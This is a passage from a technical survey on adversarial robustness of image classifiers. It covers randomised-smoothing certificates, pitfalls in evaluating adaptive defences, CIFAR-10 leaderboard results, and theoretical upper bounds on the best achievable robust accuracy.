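g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c

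Although the definition involves noise, g itself is deterministic, because the probabilities for a given picture are fixed numbers. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same label for every alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean on the normal curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, because 97.7% of normally distributed values lie below the point two standard deviations above the mean.

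The proof for two labels considers the worst base classifier compatible with p₁. An alteration δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share p₁ of the original cloud, the one that loses most from the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its probability of giving the top label is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

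The top label keeps its majority as long as its worst-case probability is above one half, which means ‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p₁). This bound equals the general formula when p₂ = 1 − p₁. No larger radius is provable from p₁ and p₂ alone, because the worst-case classifier has these same probabilities and its top label can change within any larger radius.

With σ = 0.25, f must give the top label to about 97.7% of noisy copies to certify a radius of 0.5. At 90% the radius is 0.32, and at 60% it is only 0.06. More noise increases the radius for the same probabilities but makes the copies harder to recognise, as the ImageNet results show.

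| Noise σ | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

In each row, certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It can exceed the base network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, because g runs that network only on noisy copies. It can also exceed the network's accuracy on single noisy copies. If f were right on 60% of the noisy copies of every image, its accuracy on single copies would be 60%, but g would have 100% clean accuracy and 100% certified accuracy at radius 0.06.

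Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator samples noisy copies of the image and uses a lower confidence limit for p₁. Each certificate then has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is at most 0.1% per image, a test of 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

When the vote is too close, the procedure can abstain. An abstention has no certificate, so it can't add to certified accuracy, and clean accuracy should also count it as an error. If the procedure abstains on 100 of 1,000 images, labels 700 correctly and certifies 650 of those, clean accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 65%. A paper that excluded the abstentions only from the denominator of certified accuracy would report 650 out of 900, or 72.2%, and appear to break the bound.

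A certificate also applies to g itself, while a deployed system votes over a limited number of noisy copies. An alteration just inside the certified radius may leave the top label with barely more than half of the copies. For an image certified to a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, the formula guarantees the correct label only about 51.6% of the copies after an alteration of size 0.49. If the true share were that low, a vote over 100 copies would be wrong about a third of the time. The deployed vote's expected robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the certified accuracy of g.

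Lucas and colleagues found that repeated attacks reduce the accuracy of smoothing with fresh noise, even with 100 copies per vote, while smoothing that reuses the same noise keeps its accuracy. When they ran PGD on both versions, the results converged at around five copies. The protection evidently came from the vote, and the unpredictability of the noise added little.

### Classifiers that depend on other inputs

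Some defences adapt to a batch of test images, so the label for one image depends on the others, and the bound has to be stated for the batch. If the attacker may alter the images or leave them all unchanged, the lowest accuracy the attacker can force on a batch cannot exceed the classifier's clean accuracy on that batch. The same inequality holds when both accuracies are averaged over batches.

An invented rule answers "day" if a picture is brighter than the average of its batch and "night" otherwise. A batch holds 50 daytime pictures of brightness 0.55 and 50 night pictures of brightness 0.45. The average is 0.50, so clean accuracy is 100%. The attacker can change a picture's brightness by up to 0.03.

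| What the attacker may alter | How the result is scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One picture per batch | That picture | 100% |
| Every picture | All pictures after one joint attack | 84% |
| Every picture | Each picture after a separate attack aimed at it | 0% |

An attacker who controls one daytime picture can lower its brightness only to 0.52, which is still above the average. An attacker who controls the whole batch can also raise the other pictures by 0.03, which pushes the average to nearly 0.53, above the darkened picture. This works for any single daytime picture, and the reverse works for any night picture. But each picture that the attacker darkens also lowers the average, and no more than 16 can be wrong at once. Robust accuracy stays within the bound in all three cases but differs between them, so a paper has to state which attacker it means.

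The bound fails when the clean and attacked figures come from differently composed batches. If the evaluator measures clean accuracy on images sorted by class, half the batches contain only daytime pictures, all equally bright. None is brighter than the batch average, so the rule labels them all "night". It labels the all-night batches correctly, so its clean accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy on mixed batches is 84%, so the bound appears to be violated by 34 points. The bound holds when both figures come from the same kind of batch, because clean accuracy is 100% on mixed batches and robust accuracy is at most 50% on sorted ones.

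Standard tools can change a batch's composition unnoticed. AutoAttack, for instance, runs its later attacks on batches made up only of the images on which the earlier ones failed. A batch-dependent classifier may label those images differently in the new batches, even before any alteration. The evaluator should keep the original batches together and rerun the classifier on each complete altered batch at the end.

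For a classifier that learns from earlier inputs, the bound holds over a whole sequence of pictures if the clean and attacked runs start from the same state. If the evaluator runs the clean test first and does not reset the classifier, it will already have adapted to the test images when the attacked run starts, and may score higher for that reason alone. An attack that sends thousands of trial pictures can also change the classifier during the search, so the evaluator has to score the final alteration on a fresh copy in the state that the threat model specifies.

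Many test-time defences process each picture separately, and the ordinary bound still applies to them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked a range of defences that adapt the input or the model at test time. None was significantly more robust than a fixed classifier, and some both weakened and slowed the network they were meant to protect.

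Transductive defences retrain the model on the test inputs after the attacker has altered them, so the attacker has to choose alterations before the final model exists. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, got around this by imitating the retraining, collecting the models it produced and searching for alterations that fooled them together. Their attack broke earlier transductive defences that had withstood AutoAttack. They also found that adversarially retraining the model at test time with fresh randomness made it considerably more robust to the attacks they tried. An attacker who could predict the random draw might remove this gain.

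## Judging whether a defence is near-optimal

A small gap between clean and robust accuracy does not show that a defence is near-optimal. Robust accuracy cannot exceed the same classifier's clean accuracy, so a defence with 70% clean accuracy and 68% robust accuracy can gain at most two points of robust accuracy unless its clean accuracy also rises. A different classifier could have a higher clean accuracy and therefore a higher limit.

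A classifier can have equal clean and robust accuracy and still fall far short of the best achievable robust accuracy, which is the highest that any classifier could reach on the same data and threat model. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" labels one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly, and no alteration changes its answer, so its clean and robust accuracies are both 10%. RobustBench lists a small network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, so the constant classifier is at least 22 points below the best achievable robust accuracy.

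### What a small gap does establish

A small gap between clean and robust accuracy shows only that a defence is close to the best among classifiers with the same or lower clean accuracy. If a defence has 70% clean and 68% robust accuracy, no classifier in that group can beat its robust accuracy by more than two points, because none can exceed 70%. When clean accuracy is close to 100%, a small gap shows that the defence is close to the best of all classifiers. A defence with 99% clean and 97% robust accuracy is at most three points short of the best achievable robust accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%.

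Even this narrower claim needs the true robust accuracy, because a weak attack makes the gap look small.

A large gap between clean and robust accuracy does not rule out optimality either. In the pentagon example from the previous section, the optimal randomised rule has 100% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy.

Training experiments show that the gap between clean and robust accuracy is of little use in practice for judging whether a defence is near-optimal. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and generated images. They measured accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

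| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% | 20.31 points |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% | 24.55 points |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% | 21.99 points |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% | 20.63 points |

The first network has the smallest gap of the four and is the least robust by ten points. The last network has almost the same gap but scores 17 points higher under the same attack.

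### The current leaderboard

The same caution applies to leaderboard results across different defences. Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but RobustBench now also records the result of a stronger attack on MeanSparse. The next table lists selected entries from April 2026, with the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced for each.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
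|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse added to that network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Small network trained for certification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. It appears to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 points while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.08 points, which narrows the gap between the two from 19.97 to 18.32 points. An attack that used BPDA to get a gradient through the added operation reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

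The same thing happened to the two other MeanSparse models on these leaderboards. The robust accuracy of a second CIFAR-10 model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the original network's 71.07%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%. In all three cases, the improvement that AutoAttack measured has disappeared, but these figures are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust.

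A small gap between clean and robust accuracy does not show that a defence is near-optimal. The network trained for certification has the smallest gap in the CIFAR-10 table, at 12.09 points, but ranks 92nd. Its robust accuracy is known almost exactly, because the proof gives a lower bound of 32.24% and the attack gives an upper bound of 32.64%. The leading network's measured robust accuracy is 41 points higher. Nobody has certified that figure, but it would have to be more than 41 points too high for the network trained for certification to be the more robust of the two.

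Wu and colleagues report a model, not on the leaderboard, that has higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the leader. Their largest vision transformer, trained for 10,000 passes, has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it has 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leader. Unlike MeanSparse, an ordinary transformer has no added operation that obviously hides its gradient, but AutoAttack is the only strong attack they report results for.

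### Three ceilings

Three different limits apply to a defence's robust accuracy, and confusing them is what makes the small-gap argument seem plausible.

- The defence's own clean accuracy limits that defence alone.
- The best clean accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach on unaltered inputs.
- The best achievable robust accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach under attack.

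The best possible clean accuracy is 100% minus the Bayes error, which is the error no classifier can avoid because some inputs do not determine their label. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a collection are too blurred to tell whether they show a cat or a dog, and 60% of these show cats. A classifier does best on the blurred pictures by always answering "cat", which is wrong on 4% of all pictures. If the other pictures are clear, the Bayes error is 4% and the best possible clean accuracy is 96%.

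The best achievable robust accuracy cannot exceed the best clean accuracy, since every classifier's robust accuracy is at most its own clean accuracy. But it can be higher or lower than a particular defence's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it is higher than the constant classifier's clean accuracy of 10%. In the problem with alternating stripes of width ε, it is far lower than a perfect classifier's clean accuracy of 100%.

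*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives an exact formula for data drawn from two normal distributions, which lets us compare the ceilings in one example. Suppose each input has 101 measurements. In class "yes", the first averages 2 and the other 100 average 0.2 each. In class "no", the averages are −2 and −0.2. Every measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common.

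Without an attacker, the best classifier weights each measurement by its average. Its accuracy is Φ(√(2² + 100 × 0.2²)) = Φ(2.83), or 99.8%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.2 can erase the difference between the classes in each of the 100 weak measurements and reduce the strong measurement's average from 2 to 1.8. The best achievable robust accuracy is therefore Φ(1.8), or 96.4%.

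| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights all 101 measurements | 99.8% | 89.8% | 6.6 |
| Uses only the first measurement | 97.7% | 96.4% | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 50% | 46.4 |

The second classifier is optimal under attack, but you can't tell this from its clean and robust accuracies alone. You have to compare its robust accuracy with the 96.4% derived from the data.

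A claim of near-optimality therefore needs a lower bound on the defence's robust accuracy and an upper bound on the best achievable. The difference between them limits how much any other classifier could gain:

best achievable robust accuracy − defence's robust accuracy ≤ upper bound on the best achievable − certified accuracy

If a defence has a certified accuracy of 60% and no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 63%, the defence is within three points of the optimum. Accuracy under attack cannot replace certified accuracy in this argument, because the defence's true robust accuracy may be far lower. An attack can only show that a defence is not near-optimal. If an attack reduces a defence's accuracy to 40% and another classifier has a certified accuracy of 60%, the defence is at least 20 points below the optimum.

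### Computing the best achievable accuracy for two classes

The upper bound on robust accuracy has to hold for every possible classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues compute it from the distances between images, without training a model.

Two images conflict if they have different labels and the attacker could turn both into the same picture. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it can be robust on at most one of the two images. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget of ε, images with different labels conflict when they are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can move both to their midpoint. For ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, this means no pixel value differs by more than 16/255.

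Suppose ten cat images and ten dog images have six conflicts between them. Cat 1 conflicts with dogs 1, 2 and 3, cats 2 and 3 both conflict with dog 4, and cat 4 conflicts with dog 5. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no image appears twice. The largest matching here has three pairs, for example cat 1 with dog 1, cat 2 with dog 4, and cat 4 with dog 5. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair, so it fails on at least three of the 20 images.

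Some classifier fails on only three images. If we set aside cat 1, dog 4 and cat 4, no two of the other 17 images conflict. The classifier can then label every picture within ε of a remaining cat "cat" and every picture within ε of a remaining dog "dog" without giving any picture both labels. The best achievable robust accuracy on these images is 17/20, or 85%.

When there are two classes, König's theorem guarantees that the smallest number of images a classifier must give up equals the number of pairs in the largest matching. The number of conflicts is a worse guide because one unusual image can cause many of them.

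For whole distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues replace matching with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving probability from a cat to a dog costs 0 if the two images conflict and 1 if they do not. If T is the lowest possible average cost and the two classes are equally common, then

best achievable robust accuracy = (1 + T) / 2

In the example, three of the ten cats can move at no cost and the other seven cost 1 each, so T is 0.7 and the formula again gives 85%. In the striped problem, every point in a negative stripe can move to the next positive stripe at no cost, so T is 0 and the best achievable robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" achieves this, so it is optimal on that problem.

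The calculation is fast enough for real image collections. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives a matching method for the same optimum, with a running time that grows roughly as the number of images to the power 1.5, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of conflicts. The matching also provides an attack that replaces both images in each pair with their shared picture and works equally well against every classifier.

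Bhagoji and colleagues ran the computation on 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They compared the optimum under ℓ2 attacks with networks they had adversarially trained on the same classes. The networks fell short of the optimum, and the gap grew with the attack budget. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on MNIST, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart and need a much larger budget than the MNIST classes before the optimum falls to random guessing.

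### More than two classes

With more than two labels, counting pairs is not enough, because an attacker may be able to turn any two of three images into the same picture but not all three. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) handle this in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss...* with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently when it is not too large.

The program gives each image i a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that a possibly randomised classifier labels it correctly under the worst alteration. It then maximises the average of these numbers under one kind of constraint. For every group of differently labelled images that the attacker could turn into the same picture,

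sum of qᵢ over the group ≤ 1

The constraint holds because the classifier's probabilities for the labels of that shared picture cannot add up to more than 1. If three images conflict only in pairs, every qᵢ can be ½, which gives the 50% limit from the previous section. If one picture could come from all three, their qᵢ must add up to at most 1, and the limit is 33.3%. The problem is much harder for deterministic classifiers because finding the largest set of images without conflicts is NP-hard.

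CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and checking groups of up to ten images takes too much computation, so Dai and colleagues leave out the larger groups. Leaving them out can only raise the result, which therefore remains a valid upper bound on the best achievable accuracy. The omission made little difference at realistic budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, they found about 3 million conflicting groups of three and 10 million groups of four, and including them did not change the bound. They also calculated an accuracy that a deterministic classifier can certainly achieve, and it was nearly the same as the upper bound at small budgets.

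They then compared the optimum with the best certified models on a public leaderboard.

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Best certified model | Best achievable on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 73% | 100% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 56% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 20% | 100% |

An optimum of 100% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 means that no two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are within 4.0 of each other. Any change allowed at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so some classifier is also robust on all of the training images at that budget.

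Dai and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training can find the optimal classifier for its own training images. They trained a network with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the optimal robust accuracy was close to 100%, the network reached only about 40%, while random guessing would give 33%. Larger networks did only a little better. They suggest that either the networks cannot represent the optimal classifier or training does not find it.

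### Why the optimum on a sample is too generous

A classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images by storing them and giving anything within ε of a stored image that image's label. This is optimal for the training images, but the classifier may answer at random everywhere else, so its accuracy on new images may be no better than chance.

Suppose again that pictures are labelled by coin toss, and that all of them are more than 2ε apart. No two pictures conflict, so the linear program gives a best achievable robust accuracy of 100%. But no classifier's expected robust accuracy exceeds 50% on new pictures labelled the same way.

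On average, the program's result is at least as high as the best robust accuracy achievable on the whole distribution. Any one classifier's robust accuracy on a random sample equals its true robust accuracy on average, but the program chooses the best classifier for each sample after seeing the labels. With few images and many pixels, the result can be much too high, because most of the images that would conflict are missing from the sample.

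The result is still an upper bound on average, and it is informative when it is low. If the program gave 65% for a large random sample, there would be good reason to think that a defence with 63% certified accuracy was near-optimal. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the program gives 100%, which doesn't rule out any accuracy. The comparison in the table above has the same weakness, since the certified models' accuracies come from new images and the optimum comes from the training images.

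### The 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, claim that the distribution itself imposes a much lower ceiling, with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reaching 67.49% at most. The best certified training result they list is 62.84%, from 2023. If their bound is right, that leaves less than five points to gain.

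The ceiling is for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Their method has four steps.

1. Estimate from the images how likely each class is to produce any given picture.
2. Spread each image's label evenly over all the pictures within ε of it, since a robust classifier has to give them all that label.
3. Find the regions where each label now has the most weight.
4. Count as errors everything within ε of a region that belongs to another label, and everywhere else count the labels that are in the minority.

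The spreading in step 2 makes the classes overlap more, and Zhang and Sun prove that it cannot reduce the Bayes error. They know the true distribution for Moons, an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes. The Bayes error there rises from 8.54% to 9.24% at a budget of 0.15, and step 4 gives a ceiling of 85.72%. Their trained network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%, which appears to be within 1.5 points of the optimum.

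But steps 2 and 4 both allow for the attack, and counting it twice can make the ceiling too low. Suppose two tiny clusters of equal size, one for each label, are 2.5ε apart. Step 2 spreads each into a cloud that reaches ε in both directions, leaving a gap of 0.5ε between the clouds. A quarter of each cloud is within ε of the other, so step 4 counts 25% as errors and gives a ceiling of 75%. Yet a boundary halfway between the original clusters is 1.25ε from both, so no allowed alteration can move a point across it, and robust accuracy is 100%.

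The formula therefore doesn't give a valid upper bound for every dataset, and 67.49% is an estimate, not a proven limit. The estimate also depends heavily on step 1. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. This works well when each example has only two measurements, as in their artificial datasets. But each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With that many values, even 50,000 images are very sparse, and the result depends largely on the width of the bumps.

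Zhang and Sun estimate the ordinary Bayes error at 3.1–5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the best possible clean accuracy would be at most 96.9%. However, the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey has a clean accuracy of 99.50%. Zhang and Sun point out that people disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images when asked to label them again. This shows that some images are ambiguous to people, but a classifier can evidently predict the official labels more accurately than the estimate implies.

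A certified result from 2019 is slightly above the 67.49% ceiling. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined randomised smoothing with adversarial training and certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images as robust within an ℓ2 distance of 0.435, which covers every change of up to 2/255 per value. The excess is only 0.7 points, about one and a half standard errors on 10,000 images, and they reported the best of many models on the same test images. The result is weak evidence against the ceiling by itself, but it removes the five points of room below the ceiling that the comparison with 62.84% seemed to leave.

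The AutoAttack results at 8/255 are stronger evidence against the ceiling, although they cannot refute it. Robust accuracy cannot increase as the perturbation budget grows, so a classifier with a true robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 would have at least that at 2/255, nearly eight points above the ceiling. However, 75.28% is an upper bound from one set of attacks, and the best known attack on MeanSparse has since lowered it to 73.10%.

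The ceiling holds only if changes of at most 2/255 can fool the leading network on at least 32.5% of images. AutoAttack, which could make changes four times as large, fooled it on only 26.3%, leaving a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack would therefore have to have missed very small changes that fool the network on at least 6% of the test images, more than 600 in total. That is possible, but the leaderboard's results for ordinary adversarially trained networks show no sign of it. Other attacks have rarely lowered the AutoAttack figure for those networks by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

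### How much clean accuracy the best robust classifier gives up

The best robust classifier may differ from the most accurate one, as in the example with 101 measurements. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on how far apart they can be when there are two classes and the classifier can take any form.

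They compare the decision boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with that of a classifier that is optimal under attack. Within any bounded region, the distance between these boundaries is at most

C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and Cε if it is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. The theorem assumes that both classes vary smoothly near the boundary and that one steadily becomes more likely than the other on moving away from it. Close to such a boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so moving it slightly costs little clean accuracy. Morris and colleagues conclude that the severe trade-offs in earlier papers come from restricting the classifier to simple forms, such as straight boundaries.

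The theorem limits a distance, not the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose an input is a single measurement with an average of 2 in one class and −2 in the other, again with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 0 with or without an attacker, so it doesn't move. Clean accuracy is 97.7%, but if the attacker can change the measurement by 1, the best achievable robust accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%, so even the optimal defence has a gap of nearly 14 points.

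Morris and colleagues also prove a version of their result for classifiers learned from a limited number of examples. With d measurements per input, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that expression is a number with more than 6,900 digits. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and photographs are far more regular than the worst case. The experiments with generated images suggest that feasible amounts of extra data still help a great deal. Wu and colleagues used 50 million generated images, and the leading network on the leaderboard used 300 million.

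### Whether people set the limit

Extra data and larger networks may stop improving robust accuracy well before it reaches 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), which introduced the leading network, fits curves to how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves with network size, data and the quality of generated images. The curves level off at about 90%, and getting close to that by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

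Bartoldson and colleagues also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the altered images no longer look like their original class. If that is right, a change of 8/255 can alter the true label of some CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, although robust accuracy assumes it never does. A classifier that gave the same answers as people would then be marked wrong on those images.

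Neither 90% figure is the kind of upper bound needed to prove that a defence is near-optimal. The first comes from extending a curve well beyond the data, and a new training method could follow a different curve. The second describes human performance, and a classifier may be able to use details that people miss. An altered cat that looks like a dog forces an error only if the attacker could have made the same picture by altering an image of a real dog. The matching calculation found no such pair among the training images, but the sample may be too small to contain one.

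The 90% estimate is more useful for judging how much defences could still improve. If the best achievable robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 90%, the leading network is at least 16 points below it, because its true robust accuracy is at most the 73.71% measured under attack.
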